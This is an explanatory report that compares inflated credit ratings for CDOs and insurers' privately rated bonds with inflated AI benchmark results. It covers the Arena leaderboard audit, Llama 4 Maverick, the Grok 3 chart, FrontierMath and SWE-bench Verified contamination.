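A bank creates a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, by pooling loans or bonds and selling claims on the pool in layers called tranches. Investors in the top tranche are paid first, so that tranche can earn a AAA rating even when many of the underlying debts are risky. A bank generally wants the AAA tranche to be as large as possible, because investors will accept a low yield on it.

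Rating agencies used statistical models to work out how large the tranche could safely be. The results depended heavily on the analysts' estimates of how likely the debts were to default, and to default together.

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and found that S&P often approved a larger AAA tranche than its main model supported. S&P made the largest upward adjustments to CDOs for which the model supported the smallest AAA tranches. The likely good reasons for overruling the model, such as a pool manager with an excellent record, explained little of this pattern. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades, so the analysts' judgement seems to have made the ratings less accurate.

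### Telling shopping from catering

Rating shopping can inflate ratings even when every agency is honest. Ratings can also be inflated by catering, in which an agency loosens its standards to match a more lenient rival and keep the customer. A rule requiring issuers to disclose every rating they requested would expose shopping but would not show which agencies had loosened their standards.

Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *Credit Rating Crisis*, found signs that issuers shopped for ratings. Tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded later, as one would expect if other agencies had refused to give the grade the issuer wanted. Tranches rated only by S&P did worse than those rated only by Moody's or only by Fitch. But more than 80% of tranches had two or three ratings, so this kind of shopping can't explain most of the collapse. The paper also blames the agencies' honest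 mistake of relying on models that underestimated how many borrowers would default together in a national downturn.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, set up four tests for which the two explanations predict different results. They used 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 and had detailed model inputs from both Moody's and S&P for 716 of them.

| What they compared | Prediction if issuers only shopped | Prediction if agencies catered | Finding |
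|---|---|---|---|
| AAA tranches with two ratings and with one | Two ratings do better | Two ratings do no better | Two ratings did worse |
| An agency's adjustments and its rival's assumptions | No relation | More generous when the rival is more lenient | More generous |
| Adjustments and later downgrades | No relation | Larger adjustments, worse downgrades | Worse downgrades |
| Early disagreement about risk and later downgrades | No relation | The agency that saw more risk downgrades further | It downgraded further |

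When the CDOs were new, investors trusted a second rating and demanded about 0.05 percentage points more yield on CDOs with only one. On a typical deal, a second AAA rating raised the price by about $1.5 million and cost about $500,000. Yet the odds of a later "event of default" (a breach of conditions in the CDO's own contract) were only 0.28 times as high for CDOs with one rating as for those with two. This measure is useful because the agencies had no say in it, whereas they decided the downgrades themselves.

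The finding is the opposite of Benmelech and Dlugosz's. Griffin and colleagues point out that the earlier work followed the debts inside the CDOs instead of the CDO tranches, and that its data ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades. Their own comparison is also limited, because only 11% of the deals had a single rating, and these may have been unusual in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

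Moody's and S&P's estimates of default probability for the same collateralized debt obligation (CDO) differed by 30% on average, and their assumptions about debts defaulting together differed by 57%. Their grades still hardly differed. Among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, 96.3% by value received AAA from both. The agencies reached the same grades partly by adjusting towards each other. When Moody's model supported 10% more AAA debt than S&P's did, S&P raised its own result by about 7%. When S&P's assumptions about the debts were more lenient by the same amount, Moody's raised its result by 3.5%.

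CDOs with large adjustments had more downgrades than others. This is evidence against the possibility that the adjustments reflected strengths in a deal that both agencies noticed but only one of their models took into account. If they had, those CDOs should have done at least as well as others.

Bankers could pressure a rating agency by selectively passing on another agency's early findings or by threatening to take their business elsewhere. Eric Kolchinsky, who had managed a team at Moody's, told the official inquiry into the financial crisis about refusing a single questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted. Griffin and colleagues note that agencies cater to issuers only because issuers can shop around for ratings.

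### What S&P and Moody's admitted

Statistics can show that ratings moved in the direction of an agency's financial interest, but not what its managers were thinking. Some evidence of their thinking came out when the US government challenged the agencies over their conduct before the crisis.

In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia. In an agreed statement of facts, it admitted that when it decided how to test and introduce updates to its CDO model, it had partly considered how the updates would affect its business with issuers. It also acknowledged that in 2007 it kept issuing and confirming high ratings while its staff were increasingly aware of problems with the securities.

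Moody's agreed in January 2017 to pay nearly $864 million to the Justice Department, 21 states and the District of Columbia. It acknowledged using more lenient standards for some securities than the ones it had published, without telling the public.

Neither company admitted breaking the law, and both had reasons to settle besides guilt, including the cost of a trial. Lawyers for both sides also negotiated the wording of the statements. Still, S&P's admission about its model is direct evidence that commercial concerns affected how it produced ratings, which is the central claim of the catering theory. The settlements don't show how many ratings would have been different without those concerns.

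### The reputation defence

Agencies have long replied that the need to protect their reputation keeps them honest. The Progressive Policy Institute defends issuer-pays on similar grounds in *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), citing evidence from the crisis that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, those with lower ratings defaulted more often over ten years. It concludes that investors get a stronger and less biased signal when issuers pay for ratings than when investors or the government do.

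The default record shows that the ratings contained information, but it doesn't rule out inflation. If an agency raised every grade by three notches, securities with lower grades would still default more often than those with higher grades. Investors who bought AAA tranches needed them to be about as safe as other AAA debt, not just safer than BBB tranches.

Bae and colleagues' result is better support for the reputation defence, at least for corporate bonds. Reputation probably restrains an agency most where its mistakes show up quickly. Corporate bonds are relatively simple, and the same large companies borrow year after year, so investors have many chances to notice an agency's mistakes. CDOs were new and complicated, and there were few defaults to learn from during the boom.

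### Reforms after the crisis

The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 required federal regulators to stop relying on credit ratings in their rules. It also required rating agencies to disclose more about their methods and made them easier to sue, but it left the issuer-pays model in place.

Studies of how regulation affects ratings have found mixed results. In 2015 Dimitrov, Palia and Tang reported that agencies rated corporate bonds lower after the Dodd-Frank Act, but also gave more false warnings, and that investors learned less from their downgrades. The agencies seem to have become stricter to protect themselves, without becoming more accurate. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, a study of government debt from 2000 to 2016, found more encouraging results. S&P's and Moody's ratings tended to be higher after Fitch gained market share, but regulatory pressure on the agencies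 weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

Evidence on newer CDOs is limited. Owlett (2016), a student thesis, repeats Griffin and colleagues' comparison on deals made after the crisis and finds that CDOs with two ratings now suffered fewer downgrades than those with one. S&P and Moody's also disagreed less often about which tranches deserved AAA. Owlett suggests that issuers had begun consulting agencies informally before requesting a rating. A rule requiring disclosure of formal requests would miss these conversations.

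### Private ratings held by insurers

Dodd–Frank's instruction applied to federal regulators, but US states regulate insurance. They coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose rules still use ratings to set how much capital an insurer must hold against possible losses on each bond. A 2021 reform increased the benefit of a higher rating. Previously, AAA and A− bonds both carried a basic capital charge of 0.39%. The new charges were 0.16% for AAA and 1.02% for A−, so the capital required for $100 million of A− bonds rose from $390,000 to $1.02 million.

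Insurers increasingly hold bonds with private letter ratings, which the agency shows only to selected parties. These ratings count towards capital requirements just as public ones do. Drexler and Polacek, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, put life insurers' holdings of such bonds at $478 billion in 2025, about ten times the amount in 2017, when the NAIC first proposed the reform.

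In *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit*, Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the insurers whose capital requirements rose most under the reform also shifted most towards privately rated bonds. To check for inflated ratings, they compared bonds from the same company in the same quarter. Capital charges were about 1.9 percentage points lower on the privately rated bonds than on the publicly rated ones. The reform appeared to have made insurers' portfolios safer, but about half of the improvement disappeared when the researchers corrected for inflated private ratings.

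Drexler and Polacek compared default rates, counting a bond as in default when it fell into the NAIC's lowest category. Investment-grade bonds with private ratings defaulted at a rate of 0.43% a year, compared with 0.09% for those with public ratings. After accounting for other differences between the bonds, they estimate that private ratings were inflated by about three notches among investment-grade bonds and one notch overall. Below investment grade, bonds with private ratings did no worse than those with public ones. There were only 64 defaults among all the privately rated bonds, so a few more or fewer could change the estimates noticeably.

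Investors do not seem to have been fooled. Privately rated bonds yielded 1.26 percentage points more than publicly rated bonds with the same grade. Among bonds with similar yields, knowing which ones were privately rated did almost nothing to help Drexler and Polacek predict default. Part of the extra yield also compensated investors for holding bonds that are hard to sell, so a study that treated the whole gap as hidden default risk would overestimate the inflation.

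These results complicate the case against issuer-pays, because Drexler and Polacek describe private ratings as ones that investors pay for. Changing who pays helps only if the new customer wants an accurate rating, and an insurer that wants a lower capital charge benefits from a high grade as much as a borrower does. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found something similar at Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency that tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields.

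The agencies dispute how serious the problem is. In May 2026 Li, Oh and Ricciardi of Columbia Business School reported that insurers wrote down privately rated bonds more often than publicly rated bonds with the same regulatory grade. Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026), of the rating agency KBRA, replied that a write-down is an accounting decision, not a default. They added that the strongest results came from bonds below investment grade, which made up about a tenth of the privately rated total. They also argued that even if the Columbia estimates were right, insurers would need only about $4 billion more capital, or 0.5% of what they had.

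KBRA has a stake in the argument, since insurers and issuers pay it for ratings, but some of its objections are fair. Drexler and Polacek partly answer its objection about write-downs by using defaults. However, they found the inflation in investment-grade bonds, whereas the Columbia results were strongest below investment grade. The researchers agree that private ratings understate risk but disagree about which ones do. The $4 billion figure is an industry total, so it shows little about individual insurers. Gschossmann and colleagues found that insurers with the least capital to spare moved most strongly into privately rated bonds.

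The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* describes an NAIC report on private ratings in which smaller agencies' grades differed from the NAIC's own by an average of 3.01 notches, compared with 1.9 for larger agencies. The NAIC later withdrew the report, which rating agencies had argued over.

The NAIC nevertheless gave itself the power to overrule ratings it considers unreasonable. The power took effect on 1 January 2026, but Clifford Chance's *NAIC Fall 2025 National Meeting Summary* (2026) noted that the necessary systems were not ready. By August the system was operational, according to the minutes of the NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force* (2026), and a separate plan for vetting the rating agencies was under revision. It will take several years of default data to show whether the power makes ratings more accurate.

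### How far the comparison with AI rankings goes

Credit ratings are absolute grades, so an agency can raise one borrower's grade without lowering another's. On a leaderboard, a lab that inflates its score pushes its rivals down the ranking, which gives them a reason to look for gaming and expose it. Companies that issue bonds have less reason to complain about each other's ratings, especially if their own are inflated too.

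Regulation also makes a high rating valuable to investors who don't believe it, such as an insurer that wants to hold less capital. AI leaderboards have no comparable legal force, so labs that game one depend more on readers not noticing.

The biggest difference is that defaults eventually show whether credit ratings were accurate, while few AI rankings face such a test. To find out whether a model's rank is inflated, researchers usually have to test the models again or examine how the publisher produced the scores.

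## Audits of the Arena leaderboard

In April 2025, Shivalika Singh and 12 colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the most thorough audit of how Arena collects and uses its votes. They studied 243 models from 42 developers and concluded that Arena's policies favoured a few large companies.

Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked for Cohere, an AI company whose models Arena ranks. In November 2024 they noticed that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in few comparisons. When they raised this with Arena's organisers, they learned that some labs were privately testing several versions of a model. They therefore had a grievance, but they also had data that most outsiders lack.

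LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* accepts some of the paper's recommendations and disputes several of its numbers. Some of those numbers are counts of what happened on the site, and others come from experiments or simulations. The simulation results are the easiest to dispute.

### Counting private models

Labs often put unreleased models on Arena under code names. Arena leaves these comparisons out of the data it publishes, so Singh and colleagues used a script to collect their own. From January to March 2025 it recorded 5,864 comparisons, about 150 a day. The script asked each pair of models "Who are you?" and then a trivial question, such as what the capital of England is, and voted for a tie. Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, so the script should not have affected the ranking.

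The script found 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google, seven from Amazon and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

These counts depend on the models' answers about who made them. One code-named model named Google as its trainer 220 times, but some of the Meta attributions rest on one or two answers. The answers can also be wrong. Arena's own experimental routers, which pass prompts on to other companies' models, identified themselves as ChatGPT. A model that another company built on Meta's freely available Llama might likewise identify itself as Meta's. Still, LMArena disputed many of the paper's figures in its reply but not this one, so a large error seems unlikely. The paper dates all 27 to March, although its records show at least two of them on the site in February.

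Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of private models, so the count does not show that Meta picked the best of 27 scores. They also note that the lead sometimes changed quickly. Google took first place on 14 November 2024, lost it to OpenAI on 20 November, and regained it a day later with another version of Gemini. They argue that a lab could hardly do this without testing several versions at once. That is plausible, but Google could also have been releasing successive versions of one model as it finished them.

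The two sides also disagree about who could test privately. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy for preferred companies. LMArena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many models as the site had room for. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues count six and say Cohere had never tested privately before their study began.

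Both accounts can be true if the policy was open to everyone but only some labs knew how much it allowed. LMArena partly conceded this by promising to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions. It does not dispute the most important fact, that a lab could test many versions and Arena would publish results only for those the lab released.

### How much private testing raises a score

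Singh and colleagues ran two small experiments on Arena. In one, in March 2025, they entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B model without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap. With margins of about 20 points on each score, chance will often produce a 17-point gap. But this doesn't answer the complaint, because a lab that can publish the higher of two scores benefits from chance whether or not the gap is statistically significant.

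The other experiment used two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Judging by the published margins, chance would produce a gap this large between equal models only about 3% of the time. Voters probably did like one version more than the other, although one pair is limited evidence.

The simulations caused the sharpest disagreement. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage, and about 50 points from testing 20 versions in another. More versions should bring a larger gain, so the two figures can't come from the same assumptions. LMArena objected that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary, and estimated a gain of about 11 points from 50 versions with 3,000 votes each.

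Most of the difference comes from what each figure includes. LMArena's figure includes only luck, and the paper's appendix gives a similar figure for the same case, about 18 points. The 50-point figure also assumes that the versions differ in true strength, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. Under that assumption, roughly nine-tenths of the gain is real, meaning that new voters would also prefer the chosen version.

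LMArena is therefore right that fresh votes reduce the effect of luck on a score. If the early votes stay in the total, doubling the number of votes halves that effect, and ten times as many votes reduce it to a tenth. Singh and colleagues are also right that a lab testing 20 versions keeps an advantage over a lab testing one. LMArena sees no harm in that advantage, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. It also says any sizeable gain has to come from "substantial model improvements", though an episode earlier that month suggests otherwise.

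### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 and advertised an Arena score of 1,417, enough for second place. The score came from a different model, which developers could not download. A note in Meta's announcement called it an "experimental chat version". People who tried it on Arena noticed that its answers were long, chatty and full of emoji.

Meta told The Verge that it experimented with all types of custom variants, and that this one was optimised for chat and performed well on Arena. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to human voters. It published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, promised to update its policies and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd.

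Luck can't explain a difference of 30 places. Voters preferred the experimental version, so it was better by Arena's own measure. But a company that chose Maverick because of its rank would have downloaded the model in 32nd place. This is the clearest known case of a lab gaining an Arena rank that did not apply to its product. Meta disclosed the substitution, but only in a note that most readers of a ranking would never see.

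Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores. He had not led the Llama 4 team and had recently left Meta after disagreements over its direction, so he was neither a direct participant nor a neutral witness. His account fits what Meta had already disclosed about Arena, but it does not show which of the 27 private models, if any, became the experimental version.

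### Style control

Arena already had a partial defence against models that win votes by presentation. In August 2024 it introduced style control, which adds measures of style to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …))

As before, a and b are the two models' strengths. Each x measures how much more of one feature (length, headings, bold text or lists) A's answer has than B's, and each c is the weight that voters seem to give that feature. Software estimates the strengths and weights together. If voters tend to choose longer answers, length gets a positive weight, and a wordy model gets less credit for winning.

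Arena's first analysis found that answer length mattered far more than any formatting feature. Some small models with long answers, such as GPT-4o mini, fell in the adjusted ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. In May 2025 Arena made the adjusted ranking its default.

The adjustment can correct too little or too much. It missed most of what made the experimental Maverick popular, since it moved the model only from second place to fifth. It does not measure tone, flattery or emoji. It can also overcorrect, because a longer answer may contain more useful information and the formula treats that extra length the same as padding. The votes alone do not determine the right amount of correction, so Arena has to choose it, and that choice affects which labs rank highest.

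### Who receives Arena's data

Arena also shows labs what its voters ask. A lab that runs its own model sees every prompt Arena sends it. A developer whose model runs on another company's servers can generally use only the public data, or ask Arena for 20% of the conversations involving its models. Labs receive more prompts when they test more private versions. Cohere raised its share of prompts from 5.9% to 19.4% by going from one version to three.

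Singh and colleagues used comparison counts to estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. Another 29.7% went to 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 8.9% to 41 fully open-source ones.

LMArena complained that the paper put open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the lower one excludes open-weight models such as Llama, which the paper counts separately. The paper's current estimates for the two groups add up to 38.6%.

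Arena also showed some models to voters much more often than others. On their busiest days, one model from OpenAI and one from Google each appeared in 34% of the recorded comparisons, against 3.4% for the busiest model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit lab. These peaks exaggerate the usual difference. OpenAI's peak comes from 100 comparisons recorded the day after the date in the model's name, and Arena deliberately shows new models to voters more often.

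LMArena explains the imbalance by saying that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because visitors want good answers. That is a reasonable aim for a website, but the practice gives leading labs more data to help them stay ahead. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues had proposed that the site choose the pairs of models that would most reduce uncertainty in the ranking. Singh and colleagues saw no sign that Arena was doing this.

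### Training on Arena data

The data are useful largely because visitors' prompts recur. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 prompts that Arena had sent to Cohere's models and found that 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025.

They then tested how much a lab could gain by training on such data. They trained three versions of one of Cohere's smaller models for the same number of steps, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data. Each version answered the 500 questions of ArenaHard, a test that Arena's researchers had built from difficult user prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

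| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's widely repeated 112% gain comes from the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard. LMArena correctly objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result does not show a 112% gain on Arena. Singh and colleagues reply in effect that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a correlation among existing models may not hold once a lab starts training for the test.

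The experiment also leaves uncertain whether the models were overfitting, meaning that they had learned the peculiarities of Arena's prompts instead of becoming more useful. The evidence for overfitting is that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not improve, but a model can become much better at conversation without learning more facts. Open-ended questions from a source other than Arena would have been a better check. The experiment does show that Arena data can help a lab do well on tests like Arena's, though not how much any lab has used it.

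### Models that dropped out

A model can stay in Arena's table long after the site stops showing it to voters. In March and April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models averaged ten or fewer comparisons, while Arena officially listed only 47 models as retired. Singh and colleagues call the 205 "silently deprecated", but 205 and 47 add up to more than 243, so either some of the 205 are also on the official list or the list includes models outside the 243.

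The complaint that Arena treated open models worse has weaker support. About 88% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source models had dropped out, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. Differences in age or quality could explain a gap of that size, because Arena shows the strongest and newest models most often.

Models leaving the Arena can distort its ranking when users' questions change. Russian prompts, for example, grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was good at Russian but left early would have been tested on few Russian prompts, so its rank would barely have reflected that skill.

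Singh and colleagues simulated rankings of four imaginary models on two kinds of task. Removing one model halfway through, just as the tasks changed, altered the order of all four. However, they built in a very large change, with one model beating another 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second. A further simulation, with seven models, showed that ranks become unreliable when groups of models are rarely or never compared with each other. Both problems could occur on Arena, but neither simulation shows that they have changed a real model's rank.

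LMArena conceded the complaint about secrecy. It promised to explain more clearly how it retires models and to mark the retired ones.

### Rules since the audit

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish the score of every version a lab tests, with no option to withdraw it, and to limit private testing to perhaps three versions at a time. LMArena's published plans include neither measure. Instead, if a lab tests more than 10 versions in parallel, Arena plans to mark the released model's score as provisional until it has collected another 2,000 votes.

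That threshold is lenient. LMArena said it had been announcing privately tested models once they had 2,000 votes. If a lab tested exactly 10 equally good versions, and the random errors in their scores were independent, the best score at that point would be about 12 points too high on average, and the lab would not get the label. A lab could also test several smaller batches one after another.

Other changes have made the ranking easier to check. Arena has published its ranking code, and in November 2025 LMArena explained its method in a post, stressing that it has long shown margins of error. But little of the data is open. In *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* (2026), LMArena reports 50 million votes since the previous May and 145,000 published comparisons, about 0.3% as many. Outsiders can therefore check the formula but don't have the data to reproduce the full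 table.

Arena may have loosened its minimum vote requirement for privately tested models. If the 1,000-vote minimum in its 2026 rules also applies to them, the typical random error in a new score could rise from about 8 points to about 11.

No comparable audit appears to cover the period since April 2025, so it is unclear how many private versions labs now test or how consistently Arena has applied its new rules.

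### Arena's finances

Arena had no paid product during the period the audit covers. On 16 September 2025, LMArena launched its paid service, AI Evaluations, which IT之家 describes as detailed analysis based on feedback from the site's community. The company's valuation has risen quickly.

| Funding round | Raised | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | About $600 million | No paid product yet | Andreessen Horowitz, UC Investments |
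| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million | Felicis, UC Investments |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | Over $100 million | Lightspeed, Khosla Ventures |

UC Investments manages money for the University of California, where Arena began. Kleiner Perkins, Laude Ventures and others joined the January round, which Reuters reported had tripled the company's valuation in about eight months. According to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), the new investors in October included Salesforce Ventures and Dell Technologies Capital.

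None of the published lists of Arena's investors includes a leading AI lab, so TechCrunch's headline *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* is accurate about Arena's customers but not about its named shareholders. However, Arena investor Khosla Ventures was also an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed, another Arena investor, led a $3.5 billion round for Anthropic in 2025. Each fund could profit if Arena ranked the lab it partly owns too highly, though the two would favor different labs. There is no public evidence that either has tried to influence a ranking.

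Arena's best protection is that its votes are blind and come from the public. In 2025 LMArena also promised to "always be a neutral, open, community-driven space". Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, has said on the podcast *Latent Space* that labs can't pay to get on or off the public leaderboard. No outside body appears to enforce these company promises.

Arena's conflict of interest is weaker than in issuer-pays credit ratings, because a lab can't stop Arena from ranking a publicly available model. Arena's staff also don't choose the scores, but they decide which models to show more often, when to retire them and which stylistic features to correct for, so they could favour a customer without changing any votes.

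Payment could also affect a rank without any favouritism. A lab that buys detailed analysis of what voters like can use it to train a model they like more. The model's score would rise under the same rules as everyone else's, but a rival that hadn't paid would be at a disadvantage. Similarly, QS's consultants may have taught universities how to present their data.

No published study appears to show that payment has changed an Arena rank. *The Leaderboard Illusion* can't show it, because its data end about five months before Arena began selling evaluations. If large labs received better treatment in early 2025, the more likely reasons are that they had more models to test and that visitors wanted to use those models.

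The way Arena charges may affect its rules more than its scores. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that Arena's growth depends on how actively labs test and release models. A strict limit on private testing could therefore reduce Arena's sales. Singh and colleagues considered such a limit the second most urgent reform, after publishing every score.

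## Case reports on benchmark scores published by AI labs

Arena collects its own votes, but AI labs run many benchmarks themselves and publish the scores when they launch a model. The lab decides how to run each test and which results to show. Critics have documented several cases where these choices made a model look better, though the labs usually offered an explanation.

### The choices behind a score

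The number of tries a model gets can greatly change its score. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent try.

| Rule for counting the question as solved | Chance that it counts |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 60% |
| Right at least once in four tries | 97% |
| Right on all four tries | 13% |
| Right answer is the most common in 64 tries | At least 93% |

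Pass@1 grades a single answer, pass@4 counts a question as solved if any of four answers is right, and cons@64, short for consensus, grades the most common of 64 answers. A programmer who can check each answer needs only one of the four to be right, while a company automating its payments needs the model to be right every time. Consensus helps only if the right answer is the most common one, and it lowers the score if the model usually makes the same mistake on a question.

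The scoring rule affects results even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, and 100% when one right answer in four tries was enough. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%. A lab could truthfully advertise any of these figures. The lowest probably understates the models' reliability on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong.

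A lab can raise its model's score by giving it tools, such as web search, or more computing power. Scientific American reported that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored 25.4% on a test of expert knowledge without tools, 38.6% with tools and 44.4% with several agents working together. The highest score applied only to the multi-agent version, which cost $300 a month, compared with $30 for the regular one.

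A lab chooses which benchmarks and rivals to include when it publishes scores. Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, up from 68.5% for its previous model. OpenAI gave no scores for other labs' models and did not describe how it had built or checked the test. Keeping a test private protects it from leaks but also prevents anyone outside the company from checking the result.

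### The Grok 3 chart

In February 2025 xAI launched Grok 3 with scores on that year's AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reports a score of 93.3% and states that this is a cons@64 result, meaning that the model's most common answer across 64 tries was counted for each problem. The launch chart compared it with 86.6% for OpenAI's o3-mini at its high-effort setting, a score that did not use 64 tries.

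An OpenAI employee objected to the comparison. On a single try, Grok 3 scored 77.3% and the smaller Grok 3 mini 82%, according to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*. Both scores were below o3-mini's, so the choice of scoring rule had put xAI in first place. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts, although those charts compared OpenAI's models with each other.

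The complaint about this chart was fair. xAI had labelled its method, but a reader comparing the two bars would not have known that one model had 64 tries. The chart was less misleading about the models overall. *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that Grok 3 mini, in its usual mode, beat o3-mini on three other benchmarks. An AIME paper also has only 15 questions, so the gap between 93.3% and 86.6% is one question.

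### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI announced in November 2024. In December OpenAI reported that its new model o3 could solve 25% of them. The previous best score was 2%.

*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* made public the complaint that many of the mathematicians who wrote the benchmark's problems did not know OpenAI had paid for them. Epoch confirmed the main facts in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 problems still in preparation, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch conceded that it should have been more open with contributors.

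The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. An OpenAI employee said the company had not used them to guide o3's development. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model itself. The economist Paul Romer was much more critical, treating the episode as *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on the problems, but a lab can benefit from seeing a test without training on it, for example by choosing the settings that do best on those questions.

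When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it on FrontierMath and got about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had claimed. OpenAI replied that it had tuned the released version for speed (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*). In its notes on *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch suggests that OpenAI may have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different set of problems.

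The different problem sets probably can't explain the whole gap. OpenAI tested o3 on 180 problems, so its 25% score means about 45 solved, while Epoch used 290 problems. If the larger set included the original 180 and o3 had failed every new problem, it would still have scored about 16%. The rest of the gap must come mostly from differences in the model, computing power or software. Both figures could therefore be accurate, but for different systems. As with Llama 4 on Arena, the advertised score came from a different system than the one customers received.

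TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reported that OpenAI's models nevertheless took the first three places in Epoch's own tests that April. The smaller o4-mini came first with 15% to 19%, and o3 was third. OpenAI did lead on these problems, but by less than the December figure implied.

### The life of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, published in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. The model receives a description of the bug and the code as it stood before the fix. It then writes a change, which must pass tests that the model is not shown.

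Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unclear or had unfair tests. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three reviewing each task, and kept 500. It released these in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, and labs soon quoted scores on it in most major launches. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

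The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting further gains. It picked 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a specific function name. Others checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add.

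The 59.4% figure covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which were the ones most likely to be faulty. It represents 82 tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. If no model could pass those, the highest possible score would be about 84%, so the record of 80.9% was already close to the limit.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a feature from a later version of the software, which suggests that it remembered the answer. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. All three could reproduce details of some fixes, in some cases word for word. This is strong evidence that the models had been trained on parts of the benchmark, but it does not show how much this raised their scores.

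The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since calling a benchmark contaminated casts doubt on rivals' scores. An Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, did hold the record of 80.9%. But OpenAI also published evidence against its own model, and its examples of faulty tests are specific enough for outsiders to check.

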